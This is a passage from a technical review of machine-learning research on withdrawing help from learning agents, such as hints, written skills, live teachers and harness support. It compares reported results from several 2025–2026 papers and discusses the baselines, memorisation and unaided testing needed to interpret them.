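A learner that had a teacher's help may be ahead at the end of an experiment only because it learned faster. Tholl, El-Mezouar and Al Mallah (2025), in *A Comparative Evaluation of Teacher-Guided Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Autonomous Cyber Operations*, trained small agents, not language models, to defend a simulated computer network. The teacher was an agent of the same kind that had already trained for 100 episodes. In the most successful version, an extra loss term rewarded the learner for giving high probability to the teacher's recommended action, and this term disappeared after the first few updates. Averaged over ten runs, the learner reached the teacher's level by about episode 20, while an unassisted learner needed about 110 episodes. The runs were long enough for the unassisted learner to catch up by about episode 180, after which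 the help made no visible difference.

Even the gain in speed depends on already having a teacher. Training one took 100 episodes, so a developer without one would need about 120 episodes in total to reach the level that the unassisted learner reached in 110.

The form of help also affected what happened when it ended. In another version, the system blocked every action except the teacher's recommendation. Reward started high, at about 50, but fell to about 40 as the system gradually lifted the block, and fell further when the block ended abruptly. The learner had been carrying out the teacher's choices without learning to make them. With the extra loss term, a sudden end did no lasting harm, because the teacher had changed the learner's own preferences.

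GATS and RetireOPD were each trained on ALFWorld for 150 updates. Xu and colleagues noted that plain GRPO does better on ALFWorld in much longer runs, so part of the reported advantage is probably faster learning rather than a higher final score. RELAY's runs lasted 400 steps, and GRPO alone was still 4.6 points behind RELAY on the final test. This is better evidence that RELAY reaches a higher final score, but GRPO's best validation score came at step 370, so it might have kept improving with more training.

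## What the learner can do without help

Most studies of withdrawing help judge the learner by its score at the end of training. That score shows what the learner gained from help only if the test rules out several other explanations.

### What a fair test needs

Suppose a learner solves 70% of the test tasks after training with a teacher. If its prompt still contained hints during the test, the score is weak evidence of what it can do alone, so the same checkpoint needs one test with help and one without. If another copy of the learner would have reached 68% by practising alone with the same amount of computation, the help added only two points. If the test tasks came from the training set, the learner may have memorized them. The skill may also fade if the developer later trains the model for other work, and detecting that loss requires a retest after the new training.

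*SkillScaffold* (Zhong, Wang et al., 2026) reports results for an earlier method, Evolving-RL, that show why a learner should be tested without help and also compared with one trained without help. Evolving-RL trains an agent with written skills, which are short procedures placed in its prompt. On WebShop, the agent succeeded on 41.8% of tasks with its skills and 27.7% without them, so it had come to depend on them. Plain GRPO, which never used skills, reached 36.5%. On ALFWorld, the agent did not need the skills, scoring 74.8% with them and 77.0% without, but it had still learned less than it would have from plain GRPO, which reached 85.6%.

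Giving methods equal computation is harder than giving them an equal number of updates, because writing hints and making extra attempts can multiply the time each update takes. One comparison in the GATS experiments is a good model because it gave every method the same GPU hours, including the teacher's computation in the total. Measures taken during training, such as hint reliance or SocraticPO's success rate after feedback, cannot replace testing the learner without help.

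### Solution hints

*QUESTA* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2025) provides one of the cleaner comparisons. The learner, Nemotron-1.5B, trained with GRPO on hard mathematics problems. Each prompt included a hint, which was the first half of a solution by DeepSeek-R1 early in training and the first quarter later. A control run used the same problems and schedule without hints. The table gives average accuracy on five sets of competition problems, also without hints.

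| Training | Steps | Accuracy without hints |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 53.14% |
| No hints | 2,000 | 60.44% |
| Half of the solution throughout | 2,000 | 60.26% |
| Half for 100 steps, then a quarter | 1,100 | 61.05% |
| Half for 100 steps, then a quarter | 2,000 | 63.26% |

Practice on hard problems without hints accounts for 7.3 points of the 10.1-point improvement, and the hints added the other 2.8. Comparing the hinted learner only with the untrained model would have made the whole improvement look like an effect of the hints. The hinted learner also reached the final score of the learner trained without hints in about half as many steps.

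Showing the learner half-solutions as hints throughout training gave no benefit over training without hints. One possible reason is that the learner came to depend on the hints, but it also had fewer problems to practise on. Li and colleagues kept only problems that the learner solved at most four times in eight attempts when shown the hint. Using the untrained model, they counted about 1,850 such problems with half-solutions and about 10,650 with quarter-solutions.

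The shorter hints hardly made the problems easier, so it is unclear why they worked so well. Without hints, the untrained model failed all eight attempts on 14.6% of the 26,041 problems. Showing it a quarter of the solution lowered this to 12.1%, and showing it half lowered it to 0.5%. The learner trained with the shorter hints for 1,900 of its 2,000 steps, so it had little help for most of the run. This may explain why a final stage with no hints brought no further gain. Much of the gain may have come from the early half-solutions, as it seemed to come from early help in EAPO.

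Fang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Placing Puzzle Pieces Where They Matter*, present PieceHint, a method that chooses hints by importance instead of position. GPT-4 scores each step of a reference solution for novelty, difficulty and effect on the later steps. The learner sees up to three of the highest-scoring steps, and the system removes the least important one after every second visit to the problem, so the learner gets no hints after six visits at most.

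The same 1.5B learner as in QuestA averaged 62.6% on six mathematics benchmarks, without help, when hints were gradually withdrawn during training, and 60.8% when they were kept throughout. The 1.8-point gap is hard to interpret without repeated training runs. The study reports 60.4% in one experiment and 58.8% in another for what appears to be the same competing method, in which the learner sees the first quarter of each solution. The variation between experiments may therefore be almost as large as the benefit of withdrawal.

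The tables for the 1.5B learner give no score for training without hints, because the row labelled as a baseline without hints repeats the untrained model's scores. In a graph from the small-model experiments, PieceHint scored higher than ordinary reinforcement learning at every number of attempts per problem, most clearly when attempts were few. In a 7B experiment, PieceHint reached 62.9%, compared with 58.8% for GRPO and 53.4% before training.

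The learner with permanent hints scored lower once they were removed at test time than the learner whose hints were withdrawn earlier. Dependence on hints predicts this result, yet Fang and colleagues argue that their learners did not become dependent, because dependent learners would do worse without the permanent hints. Testing the first learner with hints would show how much of its ability depended on them. One of the paper's examples shows how a learner could succeed without learning much. In a problem about counting farm animals, the three highest-scoring steps include the line that calculates the final answer, 14. The learner failed all 16 attempts alone and succeeded in seven when shown these steps.

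They also trained learners on deliberately faulty hints, which is relevant to any teacher that makes mistakes. The following table again gives unaided accuracy.

| Hints during training | AIME 2024 | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 44.0% | 88.5% |
| Normal | 54.5% | 91.3% |
| Half of them corrupted | 52.8% | 90.3% |
| Least important steps | 51.2% | 89.4% |
| Importance scores assigned at random | 50.8% | 88.6% |
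| Contradictory | 50.6% | 88.9% |

Contradictory hints cut the gain from training on MATH500 from 2.8 points to 0.4, but no learner ended below its starting point, and Fang and colleagues call the losses modest. It is hard to tell whether bad hints are worse than none, because the tables give no score for a 1.5B learner trained on the same problems without hints. The automatic check and the early withdrawal of hints probably limited the damage, since a learner that follows a wrong hint to a wrong answer earns no reward and soon stops seeing that hint.

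### Written skills

In SkillScaffold, the learner, Qwen3-8B, writes the skills itself, so they contain no knowledge from a stronger model. It attempts each task four times alone, then writes four candidate skills based on those attempts. The system scores each candidate by how much it raises the probability of the successful attempts or lowers that of the failed ones. The learner then makes four more attempts, using the best candidate if its score is above zero. At test time, the learner works without these skills.

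| Test | GRPO | SkillScaffold |
|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 85.6% | 94.8% |
| WebShop, product categories used in training | 38.2% | 46.6% |
| WebShop, new categories | 32.9% | 42.0% |
| ScienceWorld, kinds of task used in training | 92.6% | 96.2% |
| ScienceWorld, related new kinds | 43.6% | 48.8% |
| τ²-Bench, customer service | 60.0% | 63.4% |

The full method's lead over GRPO was at least as large on new categories and new kinds of task as on familiar ones, which is good evidence that the learner learned something general. However, much of the gain did not require practising with skills. When Zhong and colleagues trained the learner to write skills but never put them in its prompt during attempts, it still reached 90.3% on ALFWorld and 41.5% on WebShop overall. On both benchmarks, this variant achieved slightly more than half of the full method's lead over GRPO.

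Zhong and colleagues also tested whether the learner could later do alone what it had once done with a skill. They picked training tasks on which skills had helped at an early checkpoint, then tested later checkpoints on those tasks without skills. Unaided success rose by 65.0 points on ScienceWorld, 29.6 on ALFWorld and 16.6 on τ²-Bench, and the 95% intervals for all three exclude zero. On WebShop it rose by 19.7 points, but the interval runs from 0.0 to 39.5.

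These gains show that the learner no longer needed a skill on many of the tasks, but not that the skills taught it to do them. The learner kept training between the two tests, and ordinary practice would probably have produced a large rise too, since plain GRPO also ended with 92.6% success on familiar kinds of ScienceWorld task. The main analysis has no comparison group, such as the same tasks in a run without skills. Selection may also have added to the rise. A skill is more likely to look helpful when the unaided attempts happened to go badly, so if the early score came from those same attempts, the later score would tend to be higher even if the learner had not improved.

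A gain on training tasks also doesn't show that the learner can solve new ones. A learner that meets the same ALFWorld household again can remember which shelf holds the pen without having learned how to search. One that meets the same math problem again can remember the final number, which is all a simple grader checks. The evidence for transfer in SkillScaffold therefore comes from the results on new tasks, not from the much larger gains on retested training tasks.

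Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *SKILLC*, measure dependence while training is still under way. For each task x, they define the gap

Δ(x) = expected reward with the skill − expected reward without it.

The learner, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, attempts the same task with and without the skill within a single update. Suppose three of four attempts succeed with the skill and one of four without it, a gap of 0.5 in success rate. If GRPO normalized all eight rewards together, every success would get an advantage of 1. SkillC adds a second advantage that it calculates separately for each condition. Before any further correction, this second advantage is 1.73 for the unaided success and 0.58 for each assisted success, so a success without the skill counts for more.

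While the gap is positive, SkillC also adds a bonus to all unaided attempts, including failures, and subtracts the same amount from assisted ones. This should matter less than it appears to, because the system decides which attempts get the skill, so the learner cannot earn the bonus by behaving differently. In the standard theory, such a bonus has no effect on average if we ignore clipping and adjustments for length.

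The system includes the skill in fewer attempts as the gap on validation tasks narrows. On ALFWorld, it also permanently removes the skill for a whole category of tasks once the gap falls below a threshold.

The gap between aided and unaided success can close without the learner improving, so unaided scores are also necessary. A learner that starts at 70% with the skill and 20% without it has learned to work alone if it reaches 70% under both conditions, but the gap also closes if it drops to 20% under both. Averaged over five runs, SkillC's learner succeeded without help on 90.6% of ALFWorld tasks and 74.0% of WebShop tasks, compared with 77.6% and 66.1% for GRPO. SKILL0, an earlier method that also withdraws skills, reached 85.9% and 70.9%.

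The advantage looks much smaller when compared with GiGPO, which reached 90.8% on ALFWorld and 72.8% on WebShop without skills. But GiGPO is not always the stronger baseline. In Zhong and colleagues' experiments, it scored 76.7% on ALFWorld, well below GRPO. A study with only one unassisted baseline can therefore make the same help look valuable or nearly useless, depending on which baseline it uses.

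SkillC also scored lower than GRPO on ALFWorld's simplest category, picking up an object and putting it somewhere (88.5% against 90.8%). Lin and colleagues explain that when the learner already does well, the gap is too small to guide training and the system may retire a skill too soon.

### A live teacher

Some methods let the learner consult a teacher during its attempts. After training with one of these, EAPO, the learner scored 64.07% without help, about five points higher than after training without a teacher. RelayLLM's two 1.7B learners scored 45.1% and 44.2% without help, at most about one point higher than after training without a teacher.

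In *Stochastic Teacher Intervention for Agentic On-Policy Distillation* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026), the system controls when the teacher steps in. At each turn, the learner proposes a response and the teacher assigns probabilities to its tokens. The average disagreement over the response gives a score s, and the teacher replaces the whole response with probability s/(1 + s). The teacher therefore intervenes one time in five when the score is 0.25, and half the time when it is 1. The learner then trains to match the teacher's probabilities on whichever response the system carried out, with a correction for text that the teacher wrote.

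A 1.7B learner trained with a 4B teacher and then tested alone averaged 66.0% across six kinds of ALFWorld task, weighted equally. Ordinary on-policy distillation scored 41.7%, the best competing method 62.3%, and the teacher 62.8%. On ScienceWorld, the learner also scored slightly higher than its teacher, 27.5% to 26.1%. In a separate comparison where every method that used interventions had the same number of them, this learner still led the best competitor by 1.4 to 7.0 points on each kind of task.

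This rules out more frequent help as the only reason for the lead. It does not show how far the learner would have got by practising alone, because every trained learner in the result tables had a teacher. Liu and colleagues also did not test the finished learner with interventions still available, so it is unknown how much the teacher would still help.

Liu and colleagues followed three ALFWorld training tasks from an early visit to a later one. In the first, the learner had to cool an apple and put it in a microwave. On the early visit, it tried five times to use the microwave without success before the teacher walked to it and opened it. On the later visit, the learner did this part alone. The teacher had still taken two actions earlier in the task, so Liu and colleagues describe the case as mastery of one subtask and do not claim the learner could do the whole task alone.

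In the other two cases, the teacher had stopped intervening altogether by the later visit. When the learner had to find two pens and put them in a desk, the teacher acted nine times in 24 turns on the early visit and never in 21 turns on the later one. In a task that involved cooling a bowl, interventions fell from seven to zero, and the task took eight turns instead of 19.

Completing a task with no interventions proves that the learner can do it alone at least once, but not that the system would normally leave it alone by then. On the later visit to the pen task, the listed scores were between 0.16 and 0.52, which would lead to an average of three to seven interventions over 21 turns. Even if every turn had the lowest of these scores, the chance of no interventions would be only about 4%. Repeated attempts at the same task with the teacher switched off would show how reliable the learner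 had become. Since these are training tasks, it's also unclear whether the learner had learned to search for pens or had remembered where these ones were.

### An external controller

Some help comes from a harness, a program that manages the learner's work. *Harness Annealing* (Yang, Chai and Wen, 2026) studies whether a model can take over judgments that its harness used to make. The learners answer questions about software repositories, with four levels of support. At the lowest level, they have only tools for searching and reading files. The second level keeps a record of progress and detects repeated actions. The third sets an order of work, from locating files to writing the answer. The highest level also checks drafts and can send them back.

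The learner is trained by supervised fine-tuning on recorded work by GPT-5.5, without reinforcement learning. The first recordings come from work with full support, and later stages add recordings with less and less support. The learner also has to produce the written judgments in the examples itself, such as whether the evidence is sufficient.

Yang and colleagues tested every checkpoint at all four levels of support, so their study comes closest to a complete test of the same checkpoint with and without help. The table gives the 9B learner's scores out of 100 at the lowest and highest levels on two sets of questions.

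| Latest recordings added to training | SWE-QA, tools only | SWE-QA, full support | SWE-QA-Pro, tools only | SWE-QA-Pro, full support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.93 | 66.79 | 57.96 | 66.39 |
| Full support | 71.99 | 75.70 | 74.64 | 78.25 |
| No draft checks | 77.41 | 75.66 | 77.06 | 77.54 |
| No set order of work | 77.00 | 76.45 | 77.73 | 78.30 |
| Tools only | 76.30 | 74.16 | 77.12 | 77.47 |

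Before training, full support raised the score by 7 to 8 points over tools alone. After the learner had trained on recordings without draft checks, full support added almost nothing, and on SWE-QA it slightly lowered the score. The gap closed mainly because the tools-only score rose, which is the desirable way for it to close. A 35B learner needed little support to begin with, and its best later checkpoint scored only 0.4 points higher on SWE-QA and 1.4 higher on SWE-QA-Pro, using tools alone, than the checkpoint trained with full support.

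It is less certain that the gradual reduction was necessary. A 9B learner trained from the start on tools-only recordings alone scored 72.48 on SWE-QA and 77.52 on SWE-QA-Pro without further support. The gradual method scored clearly higher on SWE-QA and about the same on SWE-QA-Pro, but its learners had trained for longer. Yang and colleagues ran each condition once and acknowledge that they had no control with an equal training budget. GPT-5.5 also graded the answers, so the learners may have gained some points by imitating a style that it grades more highly.

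How the recordings were presented made a far larger difference. When the 9B learner trained on complete transcripts of work with full support, without the added judgments, it scored 62.19 on SWE-QA with full support and 16.51 with tools alone. The missing support explains only part of this drop, since a learner trained on complete transcripts of tools-only work scored just 32.45 with tools alone.

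Yang and colleagues tested whether the learner could decide without the harness's guidance when to keep investigating and when to stop and answer. They stopped recorded tasks at 395 points, removed the harness's instructions and messages from the prompt, and had the learner make the choice. On a scale where 100 means perfect agreement with the recorded choices, its score rose from 64.43 after training with full support to 87.79 after the last stage. The learner could see the recorded reasoning just before each choice, so the test measures whether it drew the right conclusion from that reasoning, not whether it could have produced the reasoning itself.

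Better judgments about stopping did not always produce better answers. Between the "no draft checks" checkpoint and the last one, the stopping score rose by almost ten points, but the tools-only score on SWE-QA fell by about one. In one example, the more independent learner stopped a fruitless search and gave an answer, while its predecessor had kept repeating itself. But the answer relied on a function with the right name in the wrong file, and the learner had not checked it.

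### Whether the skill lasts

A model keeps the skill while its weights are fixed but may lose it when a developer trains it further, for example on another subject. A useful retest would therefore come after such training. Li and colleagues, Fang and colleagues in the PieceHint study, Liu and colleagues, and Yang and colleagues report no such test.

Existing results come from learners that kept training on the same kind of task. In the GATS and RELAY experiments, learners continued to improve after the teacher was gone. The practice would itself maintain the skill, so we can infer little from these results about what would happen if training stopped.

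Liu and colleagues tested whether their training damaged older abilities, which gives some indirect evidence about the risk. With their usual loss, the 1.7B learner's score rose from 71.3 to 74.3 on IFEval, a test of following instructions, and from 41.3 to 43.6 on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests. With forward KL instead, the scores fell to 65.7 and 36.4. A later round of training could affect skills learned with a teacher in the same way, and the choice of loss in that round may matter as much as how the teacher helped.

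To test directly whether the help has a lasting benefit, researchers could train one learner with help and another without it, give both the same further training on unrelated tasks, and then test them again on new tasks of the original kind. Both learners might lose some skill, but the benefit would have lasted if the learner trained with help kept its lead.
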